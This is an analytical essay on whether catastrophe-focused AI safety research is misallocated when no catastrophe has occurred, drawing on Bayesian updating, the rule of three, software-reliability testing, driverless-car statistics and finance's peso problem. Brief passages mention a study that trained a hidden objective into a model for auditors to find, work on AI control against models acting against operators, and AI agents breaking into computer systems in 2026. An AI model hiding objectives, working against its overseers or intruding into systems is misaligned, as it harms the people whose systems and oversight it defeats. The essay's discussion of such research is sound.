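# Evaluating catastrophe-focused AI safety research when no catastrophe has been observed

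## What is being judged when safety research is called misallocated?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Much of it deals with harms that are already common, such as models inventing facts or repeating the biases in their training data. Catastrophe-focused research is mainly meant to make an extreme failure, of a kind that has never happened, less likely or less severe. Foundations, AI companies and governments have funded it for roughly a decade, and critics have called it a poor use of money and talent for about as long.

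The results so far are compatible with opposite verdicts on safety research. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Two years later a blog post, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, summed up what followed: "Not only did the Pause fail to happen, but nothing bad happened either." If that is right, the alarm was false and the money was wasted. A post on the forum LessWrong, *trust is gone ai safety needs individuals*, draws an analogy to the Y2K computer bug instead. Programmers worked hard to fix it, the world's systems kept running, and some people then decided that the problem had been a hoax. By that analogy, a few years without disaster could mean that the safety work is succeeding. A commenter on an essay by Dylan Matthews, *the ai people have been right a lot* (2026), points out that AI may not yet have been capable of causing a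 disaster, in which case nobody can have prevented one.

### The research and its rivals

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause: people who use AI maliciously, competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and "rogue" AIs that their makers cannot control. The research is more mundane than that list suggests. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and had four auditing teams look for it; the team that could only query the model from outside failed. Redwood Research, a non-profit, works on "control", meaning safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its operators. Others study policy, such as how to restrict access to models that could help someone make a pathogen. The 17 specialists interviewed for *Big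 Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and 2024 were most enthusiastic about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests of a model's behaviour from outside, and governance.

The same people and money could be used to make ordinary products more reliable or to work on harms to people now. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) gives some idea of the demand for work on present harms. The money could also go to causes outside AI, such as malaria nets.

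### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, a catastrophe means an AI failure or misuse that causes loss on the scale of a major war, a depression or a pandemic, up to human extinction. Anything less is an incident. The law sometimes sets a much lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

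By early December 2026 no event had met the stricter definition, though AI incidents were common. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had reached number 1,697 by September, an entry about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (Torres, 2026) argues for shutting the industry down, but none of the alarming events it lists is on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The deadliest is a missile strike that killed 156 people at a school in Iran, and Torres writes only that an AI model may have played a part. Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* reported that in October executives at AI companies were preparing for the backlash after a catastrophic event. They meant something like a cyberattack on banks, power or water, and they still expected it in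 the future.

### Four charges in one word

"Misallocated" can mean at least four things, and someone who believes one of them need not believe the rest.

The bluntest charge is that the risk was never large. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, claims that humanity's death is not coming and that people who say otherwise have something to sell. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives a more detailed argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a clever enough machine could redesign itself repeatedly, faster each time, until it far exceeded human intelligence. El Louadi counts sixty years without an instance, says that this absence "demands a Bayesian update" towards scepticism, and lists "resource misallocation" among the harms of worrying. I think the direction of the update is right, but the charge also depends on how large the update should be, and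 for most of those sixty years no machine existed that could have attempted such a redesign. The record has also changed since El Louadi wrote. Torres's list includes break-ins during 2026 by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, takes a narrower view, doubting extinction but worrying a good deal about people using AI to oppress and kill others, a danger that some catastrophe-focused research addresses.

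Another criticism is that safety research may be unable to reduce the danger, even if it is real. The blog post *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* offers an analogy. Suppose people in the 1890s had rightly feared that someone would one day build bombs able to destroy cities, and that one might go off by accident. Without knowing the physics, they could have done almost nothing about it, whereas engineers in the 1940s could do a great deal. The post therefore recommends spending "low millions" on finding out whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and more if evidence of danger emerges.

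Whether the analogy holds depends on how closely present systems resemble the dangerous ones. Seven of the 17 specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up version of the language models of the day, and four expected something quite different. Researchers already have an early version of the bomb to study if the seven are right, but are closer to the 1890s if the four are. Some people inside the field are pessimistic too. *Have we already lost?*, from April 2026, reviews the main research agendas and finds that none has "really paid off in a massive way". A harsher charge is that the work made things worse, and several of the 17 thought that the safety movement had contributed to the race between AI companies by supporting the leading ones.

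Useful work might also have been done anyway. A sceptic in the comments on Matthews's essay argues that any company selling AI wants it to behave reliably and customers do not want a black box, so the market would have paid for interpretability and testing without philanthropists. The reply in the same discussion is that getting a result earlier is worth something even if it was bound to come. That seems correct, but a funder whose grant brought a method forward by two years can take credit only for those two years of use.

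The remaining charge is that some other use of the money would have done more good. Müller and Spielkamp make this case for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on discrimination by algorithms, election misinformation and the conditions of workers who train AI, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They object to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive now, although the 1% comes from expert opinion rather than observed frequency. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar complaint in a *Nature* editorial by asking why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. That may be a good answer for attention and regulation, but it helps less with a budget, because money spent on one kind of risk can't also be spent on the other.

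How much good the alternatives to safety research would do also depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. When the sceptic who commented on Matthews's essay said that malaria nets would have done more good, someone replied that nets look much worse if everybody is going to die in a few years. Someone else objected that a net only lasts three years anyway. But the first reply holds, because the usual estimates of a net's value assume that the child it saves lives a full life and earns more for forty years.

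A period without a catastrophe is direct evidence about whether the risk was small, but only weak evidence about whether the research reduced that risk, and no evidence about whether others would have done the same work anyway.

### Judging the decision and judging the result

A decision can be judged ex ante, by what the decision-maker could know at the time, or ex post, by how things turned out. A funder who paid for research against a real 5% risk of disaster made a defensible choice ex ante, depending on the price, even though in 19 cases out of 20 the disaster would not have happened even without the research.

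People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

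The original sample was tiny, but a larger study found the same effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most of them thought that outcomes *should* count. Only 44 said that outcomes should not, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

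A later experiment by Baron and Hershey, which used simple money gambles, is a closer model for a precaution than an operation is. Subjects judged a man who took $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300, and then learned what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and at 9.3 when it would have paid $300. Paying for protection is similar to taking the certain $200, and a year without a disaster is like learning that the gamble would have paid $300. So my guess is that the absence of disasters makes precautions look somewhat worse than they were, although the experiment did not test precautions themselves.

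Outcomes should still inform later decisions. Baron and Hershey illustrate this with a deck of cards. If you know that half the cards are red, you learn nothing about the deck by drawing a red one. If you don't know the proportion, you learn a little from each draw and should use it when you decide whether to draw again. The chance of an AI catastrophe is similarly unknown, so a decade without one is a legitimate reason to revise the estimate of the risk, and therefore the next budget, but it does not show that the people who set the first budget reasoned badly.

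The same caution applies to praise. Matthews, who now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, wrote in 2015 that AI risk was leading the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct charity by evidence) astray. He now says that he was plainly wrong and that the people who bet their careers on AI were right. Bregman (2026) writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he used to meet young researchers working on rogue AI and think "what a waste of talent", but has also changed his mind. Part of Matthews's case concerns his reasoning at the time rather than what happened later. He had assumed that mainstream institutions would have reacted if the issue were serious, and he now thinks that this was a poor rule. But events have vindicated only the forecast that AI would matter enormously. As his commenters pointed out, whether the research lowered the risk is a separate question.

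### A house that never burned

Four terms make these distinctions precise, and a home insurance example with invented numbers can explain them. Suppose a household insures a $300,000 house for $400 a year over thirty years and never has a fire. It has spent $12,000 and received no payout.

The *hazard rate* is the probability per year that the disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. In this example it is 1 in 1,000. The *expected loss* is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, here $300 a year. The household pays $100 more than that because a fire would ruin it. Judged in advance, that is a sensible reason, and thirty years without a fire do not make it less sensible.

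Now suppose a neighbour thinks the annual hazard rate was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. The *prior* is the probability you give a hypothesis before looking at the evidence; let it be 50% for each figure. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The probability of thirty years without a fire is about 97% (0.999³⁰) if the lower figure is right and about 74% (0.99³⁰) if the higher one is, so the ratio is 1.31. Multiplying the even prior odds by 1.31 raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 57%, so thirty years without a fire do little to settle a tenfold disagreement about the rate.

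Safety research is supposed to lower the chance of a catastrophe, so it is more like hiring an electrician than buying insurance, which only pays out after a loss. Say that new wiring cuts the chance of a fire from 1 in 500 a year to 1 in 1,000, and that a fire would cause $300,000 of damage. The new wiring then reduces the expected loss by $300 a year, even if the old wiring would never have caused a fire. But the probability of thirty years without a fire is about 94% with the old wiring and 97% with the new, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. The household can therefore learn almost nothing from its own record about whether the electrician did any good. It would have to inspect the wiring, or compare many similar houses with and without the repair.

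## How much does a disaster-free record prove?

The household and its neighbour disagreed about the size of a hazard, but both assumed that it stayed the same from year to year. A constant hazard rate is a poor assumption for AI catastrophe, but it makes the evidential value of a clean record simple to calculate and explain.

### The arithmetic of zero events

If the hazard rate is h per year and we divide each year into n short slices, the chance of a catastrophe in any one slice is about h/n. A record of T years has nT slices, so the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe is about (1 − h/n)ⁿᵀ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is exp(−0.04), or 96%. At 10% a year, it is 67%.

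The formula can also be used to find the hazard rates that would make a clean record surprising. By convention, statisticians treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Since exp(−3) is almost exactly 5%, a clean record is surprising if hT exceeds 3. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after T years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. Medical researchers use the same rule. If 1,500 people take a new painkiller and nobody reacts badly, the bound on the rate of bad reactions is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. The 95% means that any rate above the bound would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound.

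OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so by December 2026 the record since then was four years long and the bound was 3/4, or about 75% a year. The formula allows for more than one catastrophe in a year, so a rate this high is well above the chance of at least one in a given year, which is 53% if the rate is constant. Either way, the bound rules out very little. Even if each of those years had carried a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, the chance of four years without one would still have been about 20%.

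Waiting lowers the bound very slowly. It takes 300 years without a catastrophe to reach 1% a year and 3,000 to reach 0.1%. The essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, an annual rate of about 2%. All of them were epidemics, wars or famines. Under the rule of three, it would take 150 years without an AI catastrophe to exclude a risk from AI as large as the risk from all those causes combined.

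Counting something more plentiful than years, such as conversations, does not lower the yearly bound. Suppose people held a trillion conversations (an invented round number) with AI systems over the four years, and none led to a catastrophe. The bound is then three catastrophes per trillion conversations. At 250 billion conversations a year, that is again 0.75 catastrophes a year. If people hold a trillion conversations in the next year alone, the bound for that year rises to three.

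### What the record does to a belief

The rule of three only sorts hazard rates into those above the bound and those below it, whereas Bayesian updating shows how much a clean record should change the probability of a particular rate. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or some stated annual rate h. Four years without a catastrophe are certain if the hazard is zero and have a probability of exp(−4h) if it is h. The probability that the hazard is h therefore falls from 50% to exp(−4h) / (1 + exp(−4h)).

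| Stated hazard rate | Chance of four clean years | Belief in the hazard afterwards (from 50%) | Clean years needed to bring belief down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 96% | 49% | 294 |
| 10% a year | 67% | 40% | 29 |
| 50% a year | 14% | 12% | 6 |

Four disaster-free years barely weaken the case for a 1% hazard but count heavily against a 50% hazard. It is overreaching to cite them against the 1% hazard, and just as wrong to dismiss them in the 50% case by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If a precaution's value is proportional to the hazard it addresses, the record cuts that value by about 2% for someone who feared a 1% hazard, 20% for a 10% hazard and 76% for a 50% hazard.

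The calculation works even if the hazard varies from year to year, because it depends only on the total probability of catastrophe that a forecast assigned to the years already past. Suppose a forecaster said in late 2022 that there was a 90% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026. A listener who was then evenly divided between that forecast and one of no risk over the same period should now give the 90% forecast about a 9% chance of being right. If the forecaster had said 5%, the listener should still be at 49%. If the forecaster had put all of the danger after 2030, the listener should still be at 50%. The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't count in favor of that last forecast either, since the predicted period of danger hasn't begun.

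The record also does little to reduce disagreement about the risk. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a 10% annual hazard is real, while a worried researcher thinks there is a 90% chance. After four years without a catastrophe, the sceptic should be at 7% and the researcher at 86%, which narrows the gap between them from 80 percentage points to 79.

### What engineers found when they tried to prove rarity

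Engineers met this problem when they began to put computers in charge of aircraft. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical equipment in civil airliners to happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

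Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence failure-free operation could justify. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who begins with a form of complete ignorance about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the probability of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a failure-free run supports only even odds of another run of the same length. The observer would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

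Applied to AI, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next four years will be free of catastrophe and a 20% chance of a catastrophe within one year. Most people would think 20% far too high. They may well be right, but their confidence then comes from something other than the record, such as knowledge of what the systems can do or of how hard it is to kill millions of people. Littlewood and Strigini draw the same conclusion about software. An engineer who wants a typical time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

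In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one unit on test, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units running in parallel it is 114 years, though Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. Testers can't shorten the wait this way for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world to observe.

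One way to try to shorten the wait is to find and fix bugs, then extrapolate from the improvement so far, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

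Another idea was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, the system runs once a second, and the failures are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate about one system failure per hundred million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Finding out whether they are independent requires the same tests, too long to run, that redundancy was supposed to avoid. A developer who stacks several imperfect safeguards around an AI model has the same difficulty, since an input that defeats one may defeat the others.

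The most familiar version of this calculation is about driverless cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. If the cars killed people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take around 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate for proving a 20% improvement, 5 billion miles, relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't use that approximation.

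A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had roughly reached that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 55 fewer crashes involving a death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which leaves about three such crashes. Studying ordinary crashes took far less driving. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. In Austin, where there was less data, the rate was 4% above that of human drivers. More driving would help there, but it would still be limited to urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, the only roads its taxis use, according to Quartz (2026).

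In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their paper after twenty years and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests. But once the tests are long enough, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulation resembles the world and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can prove, saying it depends on the system and the available evidence.

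*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineers' mailing list, offers a more hopeful way to use a clean record. It criticises the RAND approach for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a car without abundant precautions, it argues, so the better question is how much the clean driving adds to the confidence people already had. This is a fair point, and it applies to AI as well, but the earlier confidence needs a source. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* was written by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous. Safety engineers in older industries, the essay points out, usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed models of how one fault leads to another, whereas AI companies have benchmark scores.

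### A hazard that changes

Aircraft software at least stays the same during testing. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure varied over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which would take even longer. Littlewood and Strigini add that changing a program can introduce a new fault of any size, so engineers have to watch the changed program run for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. AI companies replace their models every few months, often with much more capable ones.

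Most of the older systems could not have caused a catastrophe whatever their makers did. According to MIRI's essay, AI before ChatGPT "didn't pose a meaningful threat" because it could not design new pathogens or compete with human strategists. The first ChatGPT wrote text for people to read. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into computer systems, and far more people and companies were using agents. Years without a catastrophe in the earlier period are therefore weak evidence about the later one. By the rule of three, El Louadi's sixty years would give an upper bound of 5% on the yearly chance of a disaster, but only if a machine could have caused the disaster as easily in 1970 as in 2026.

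When the hazard changes from year to year, the probability of a clean record is exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + …)), where h₁, h₂ and so on are the yearly hazards. Suppose the hazard was 0.5% in the first year after ChatGPT's release and doubled every year, to 1%, 2% and 4%. The sum is 7.5%, so a clean record had a 93% chance. If the doubling continues, the hazards for the next four years are 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%. They add up to 120%, so the chance of avoiding a disaster in those years is exp(−1.2), or 30%.

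In that world, a catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 70% likely, but the record up to 2026 gives almost no warning of it. An observer who initially considered this path and zero hazard equally likely would have lowered the probability of this path only from 50% to 48%. An observer who knew the total hazard of the first four years, but assumed it was constant, would estimate it at 1.9% a year and expect only a 7% chance of catastrophe over the next four.

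The doubling in this example is hypothetical and steep. If the hazard started at the same 0.5% and grew by half each year, the chance of catastrophe would be 4% in the first four years and 19% in the second four. That gap is smaller than with doubling, but a forecast based on the past average would still be far too low.

The hazard could also fall as programmers remove bugs and as banks and hospitals learn to defend themselves against new kinds of attack. Assuming a constant rate would then overstate the future risk. A record with no catastrophes doesn't show whether the hazard is rising or falling, so anyone who assumes that it is rising needs evidence from outside the record.

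Sceptics can fairly complain that no one can ever refute a claim that the hazard is always about to rise. Proponents can answer this by stating the hazard's path in advance. The doubling path, for example, will soon be testable. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, an observer who started out 50% confident in that path should have dropped to 22%. Most of that fall would come in the last two years, when the supposed hazard is largest.

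The record is longer if AI counts as one more new technology. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* observes that people have developed many technologies and that none has caused a catastrophe by its measure, so novelty alone is no reason to expect much more than the historical rate. Littlewood and Strigini analyse a similar argument about software companies with a perfect history. Someone who starts with no knowledge of the success rate and then sees n successes in n attempts would put the probability of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 technologies without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe would therefore be 1%.

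But the formula assumes that the next case belongs in the same class as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar even two software products are. It is harder still to say whether AI resembles the steam engine. The historical essay gives reasons to class AI instead with things that have caused catastrophes and extinctions before. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, a little like new diseases and invasive species, and they may learn to coordinate and seek power as groups of humans do.

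### Safe anyway or made safe

Even a long record with a steady hazard would not settle the question that matters most to a funder, which is how much precautions reduced the risk. Risk engineers distinguish inherent risk, which would exist without any precautions, from the residual risk that remains after them. MIRI's essay describes the difference between the two as the value a company gets for its safety spending. Observers see only the events that residual risk produces.

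Two hypotheses can predict the same clean record. Under the first, the inherent hazard of AI is 1% a year and safety research has changed nothing. Under the second, the inherent hazard is 10% a year and safety research has removed nine-tenths of it. Both leave a residual hazard of 1% a year, so four clean years have a probability of 96% under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. More time doesn't help, because a thousand years of observations would also have the same probability under both. Yet the research was useless under the first hypothesis, while under the second it cut the annual chance of catastrophe by nine percentage points. The household with the new wiring was better off because it knew what the old wiring was like, so it could in principle have learned something from a long enough record.

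The record counts against one possibility, that the danger was large and the precautions failed. Suppose each of the three hypotheses had a probability of one-third before the four years began, and the hazard was 10% a year if the precautions failed. Afterwards, "safe anyway" and "made safe" each rise to about 38%, and "dangerous and unprotected" falls to about 25%. The disaster-free years therefore support both "safe anyway" and "made safe", as they did after Y2K.

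Precautions also tend to increase as danger does. If a company adds safeguards whenever its tests look worrying, the inherent hazard can rise for years while the residual hazard stays flat. The record would look the same as if the technology had always been harmless, until the safeguards stopped keeping pace.

Researchers can judge the safety of Waymo's driverless cars by comparing them with human drivers on the same streets. AI safety research has no similar baseline, because nobody can observe a world in which it wasn't done. Comparing AI companies would help with small harms that affect only a company's own customers, but a catastrophe caused by the most careless company would also harm the customers of the most careful one, and extinction would leave nobody to record it.

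A clean record can also hide a precaution that doesn't work. MIRI's essay gives the example of a flat spare tyre, which the driver may not notice until another tyre fails. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open for years before anyone needs to close it in a fire. Engineers therefore often rate emergency equipment by how often it fails when it is needed (per "demand"), rather than by hours without an accident. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear industry guidance that told assessors never to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. For AI, the number of demands may be close to zero. If no system has yet made a serious attempt at something catastrophic, the safeguards against one have never been needed, and the four clean years are evidence that attempts are rare, but not that the safeguards would work.

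## How does finance reason about a disaster missing from its sample?

Economists have argued since the 1970s about how to judge people who pay for protection against a disaster that doesn't arrive. The first case was the Mexican peso, which Mexico fixed at 12.5 to the US dollar in 1954 and still held there in the early 1970s. Traders could also buy and sell pesos *forward*, agreeing on a price today for pesos to be delivered later. If everyone had trusted the peg, the forward price would have stayed close to the official rate, but it was persistently lower. Anyone who bought pesos forward and sold them at the official rate on delivery made money month after month, and the forward sellers seemed unable to learn from their losses. Then, at the end of August 1976, Mexico gave up the peg, and the peso soon lost more than a third of its value in dollars.

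A *peso problem* is the error of judging prices or forecasts irrational because the rare event factored into them is missing from the sample. The Philadelphia Fed (2000) explains that a market can look flawed when it isn't, because its prices reflect extreme possibilities. Kenneth Rogoff studied the peso market in an unpublished MIT paper of 1977. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, pointed out that the standard tests of whether a forward market uses information well are not always valid when there is a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate. Krasker's example was trade in German marks during the hyperinflation of the 1920s, where the rare event was presumably an end to the inflation.

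### A forecast that misses every month

Call the pegged value of the peso 1. Suppose the chance of a devaluation in the coming month is p, and that a devaluation would cut the peso's value by a fraction d. The best forecast of next month's value is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − d) = 1 − pd.

This forecast is too low by pd in every month without a devaluation and too high by d − pd in a month with one. Weighted by their probabilities, the two errors cancel. For example, if the peso has a 2% monthly chance of falling 40%, the forecast is 0.8% too low in each quiet month and 39.2% too high when the peso falls. A 2% chance means an average of 49 quiet months for each devaluation, and 49 errors of 0.8% add up to 39.2%.

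An economist whose sample ends before the devaluation sees only the 0.8% errors, all in the same direction. The usual test compares the average error with how much the errors vary. Because these errors hardly vary, the test gives overwhelming evidence that the traders were irrational, and each further month without a devaluation strengthens this false result. A more useful approach is to calculate how likely a sample with no devaluation was if the traders were right. If the probability of devaluation was 2% a month, there was a 62% probability of two years without one, so luck is a plausible explanation. Luck is a much weaker explanation for ten years without one, which had a probability of only 9%.

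The forward price reveals only the product of p and d, so quite different beliefs can produce the same price:

| Monthly chance of devaluation | Size of the fall | Miss in each quiet month | Chance of two quiet years | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 79% | 30% |
| 2% | 40% | 0.8% | 62% | 9% |
| 4% | 20% | 0.8% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 8% | 10% | 0.8% | 14% | under 0.01% |

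Ten years without a devaluation nearly refute a trader's fear of frequent small devaluations, but do little to refute a fear of a rare collapse. After each quiet year, someone defending the traders can therefore claim that the feared event was always a little rarer and a little larger than people supposed. The revised claim would imply the same price, and the quiet years would be weaker evidence against it each time.

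The devaluation of 1976 showed that p was above zero, but it didn't prove the traders' forecast right either, because a single event fits 1% a month about as well as 4%. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* treats the peso problem as one of three leading explanations, along with bubbles and risk, for the poor forecasts that forward exchange rates gave after 1973. In its model of the peso problem, traders are rational, yet their forecast errors seem predictable. The real traders may therefore have been rational too, but the model doesn't rule out a bubble, or traders who knowingly accepted a bad price to get rid of a risk.

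### A depression that might have happened

Stock returns pose a similar puzzle. *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Ghosh and Julliard, 2012) reports that American stocks have returned about 7% a year more than one-month Treasury bills over the last century. The standard economic model of investors predicts a gap of less than 1%. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott drew attention to the discrepancy in 1985 and called it the equity premium puzzle.

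In the standard model, investors demand extra return from an asset that does badly when they are already short of money. The size of that extra return depends on their risk aversion, γ. If consumption falls by a fraction b, an extra dollar becomes worth (1 − b)^−γ times as much to them. Economists usually consider values of γ up to 10 reasonable. With γ at 4, a mild recession that cuts consumption by 2% makes an extra dollar worth 8% more, which is too little to make stocks seem very dangerous. A 40% collapse in consumption makes it worth 7.7 times as much.

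In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that investors had been allowing for a small chance of such a collapse. If stocks and consumption both fall by b in a disaster that has probability p each year, the fear of it adds roughly

p × b × [(1 − b)^−γ − 1]

to the return that investors expect from stocks over safe assets. A 1.7% chance of a 40% fall adds about 4.6 percentage points a year when γ is 4. If the disaster then stays away, stockholders also avoid an average loss of pb, or 0.7 points a year, and the historical gap comes out at a little over 5 points. Only the 0.7 points are luck. The 4.6 points are a fair reward for a danger that investors dread, and they would still be there, on average, in a sample with the right number of disasters.

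Mehra and Prescott objected that Rietz had to assume roughly a 1% annual chance of a 25% fall in consumption, with γ at 10, and that no such fall had occurred in a century of American data. Their second objection concerned interest rates. When people fear a disaster more, they should want to hold more safe assets, which pushes interest rates down. If the disaster was a nuclear war, real interest rates should have moved with the fear of one, for instance around the Cuban missile crisis, but Mehra and Prescott saw no such pattern. This objection is more useful than the first because it offers a way to test the theory even when no disaster has been observed.

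### Other countries' disasters

Robert Barro answered the first objection in 2006 by looking beyond the United States. If the chance of a disaster is 1.7% a year, one country has an 18% chance of getting through a century without one, so a single national history is a poor guide. Barro collected GDP figures for 35 countries over the twentieth century and counted every fall of at least 15% from peak to trough. Ghosh and Julliard put the number of these disasters at 65. Lu and Stachurski (2026) report in *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* that Barro estimated a 1.5–2% chance of disaster per year, with falls in GDP per person of 15% to 64%.

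Later estimates are higher, at 3–4% a year, partly because they count smaller disasters. Barro and José Ursúa set the threshold at a 10% fall in consumption and found 84 cases in 2,638 years of national data from 21 countries, or about 3% a year. Barro's own list includes a 31% fall in American GDP per person in the Great Depression and a 28% fall after the Second World War, both larger than the median disaster. Since the American sample includes disasters, the disaster explanation requires that they were too few or too mild.

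Pooling also has drawbacks. Ghosh and Julliard warn against treating the countries as independent, since their histories overlap in time and the two world wars and the Depression struck many of them at once. With 65 independent disasters, the standard error on the average rate would be about 12% (1/√65). If the 65 were local effects of five worldwide shocks, it would be about 45% (1/√5). The pooled rate also averages over countries in very different positions. An American investor in 1950 could reasonably have thought invasion and hyperinflation less likely at home than in the countries that had just gone through them.

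### Testing the disaster explanation

Ghosh and Julliard conclude that rare events probably can't explain the equity premium puzzle. Most estimates treat each year in the sample as equally likely to recur. Ghosh and Julliard let bad years count for more, as they should if America had simply been lucky, but kept the weights as close to equal as the model allowed. With data from 1929 to 2009, the best estimate of γ was still 28.5, and the probability that it was 10 or less was under 2%.

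America may have been lucky in the size of its disasters. To check, Ghosh and Julliard replaced the Great Depression in the American data, one at a time, with 58 episodes from 25 countries in which both the stock market and the economy had collapsed. The estimate of γ never fell below 10.

Ghosh and Julliard traced their disagreement with Barro to how long disasters last. Barro's calculation treats a fall that took several years as if it had happened in one. In the formula above, if the 40% fall takes four years, at 12% a year, an extra dollar is never worth more than 1.7 times what it was worth the year before, so the disaster's contribution to the yearly return drops from 4.6 points to about half a point. With realistic durations, they found, disasters would have to begin every 6.6 years to explain the premium with γ at 4, or every 10.4 years with γ at 10, whereas Barro's rate implies one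 every 59 years.

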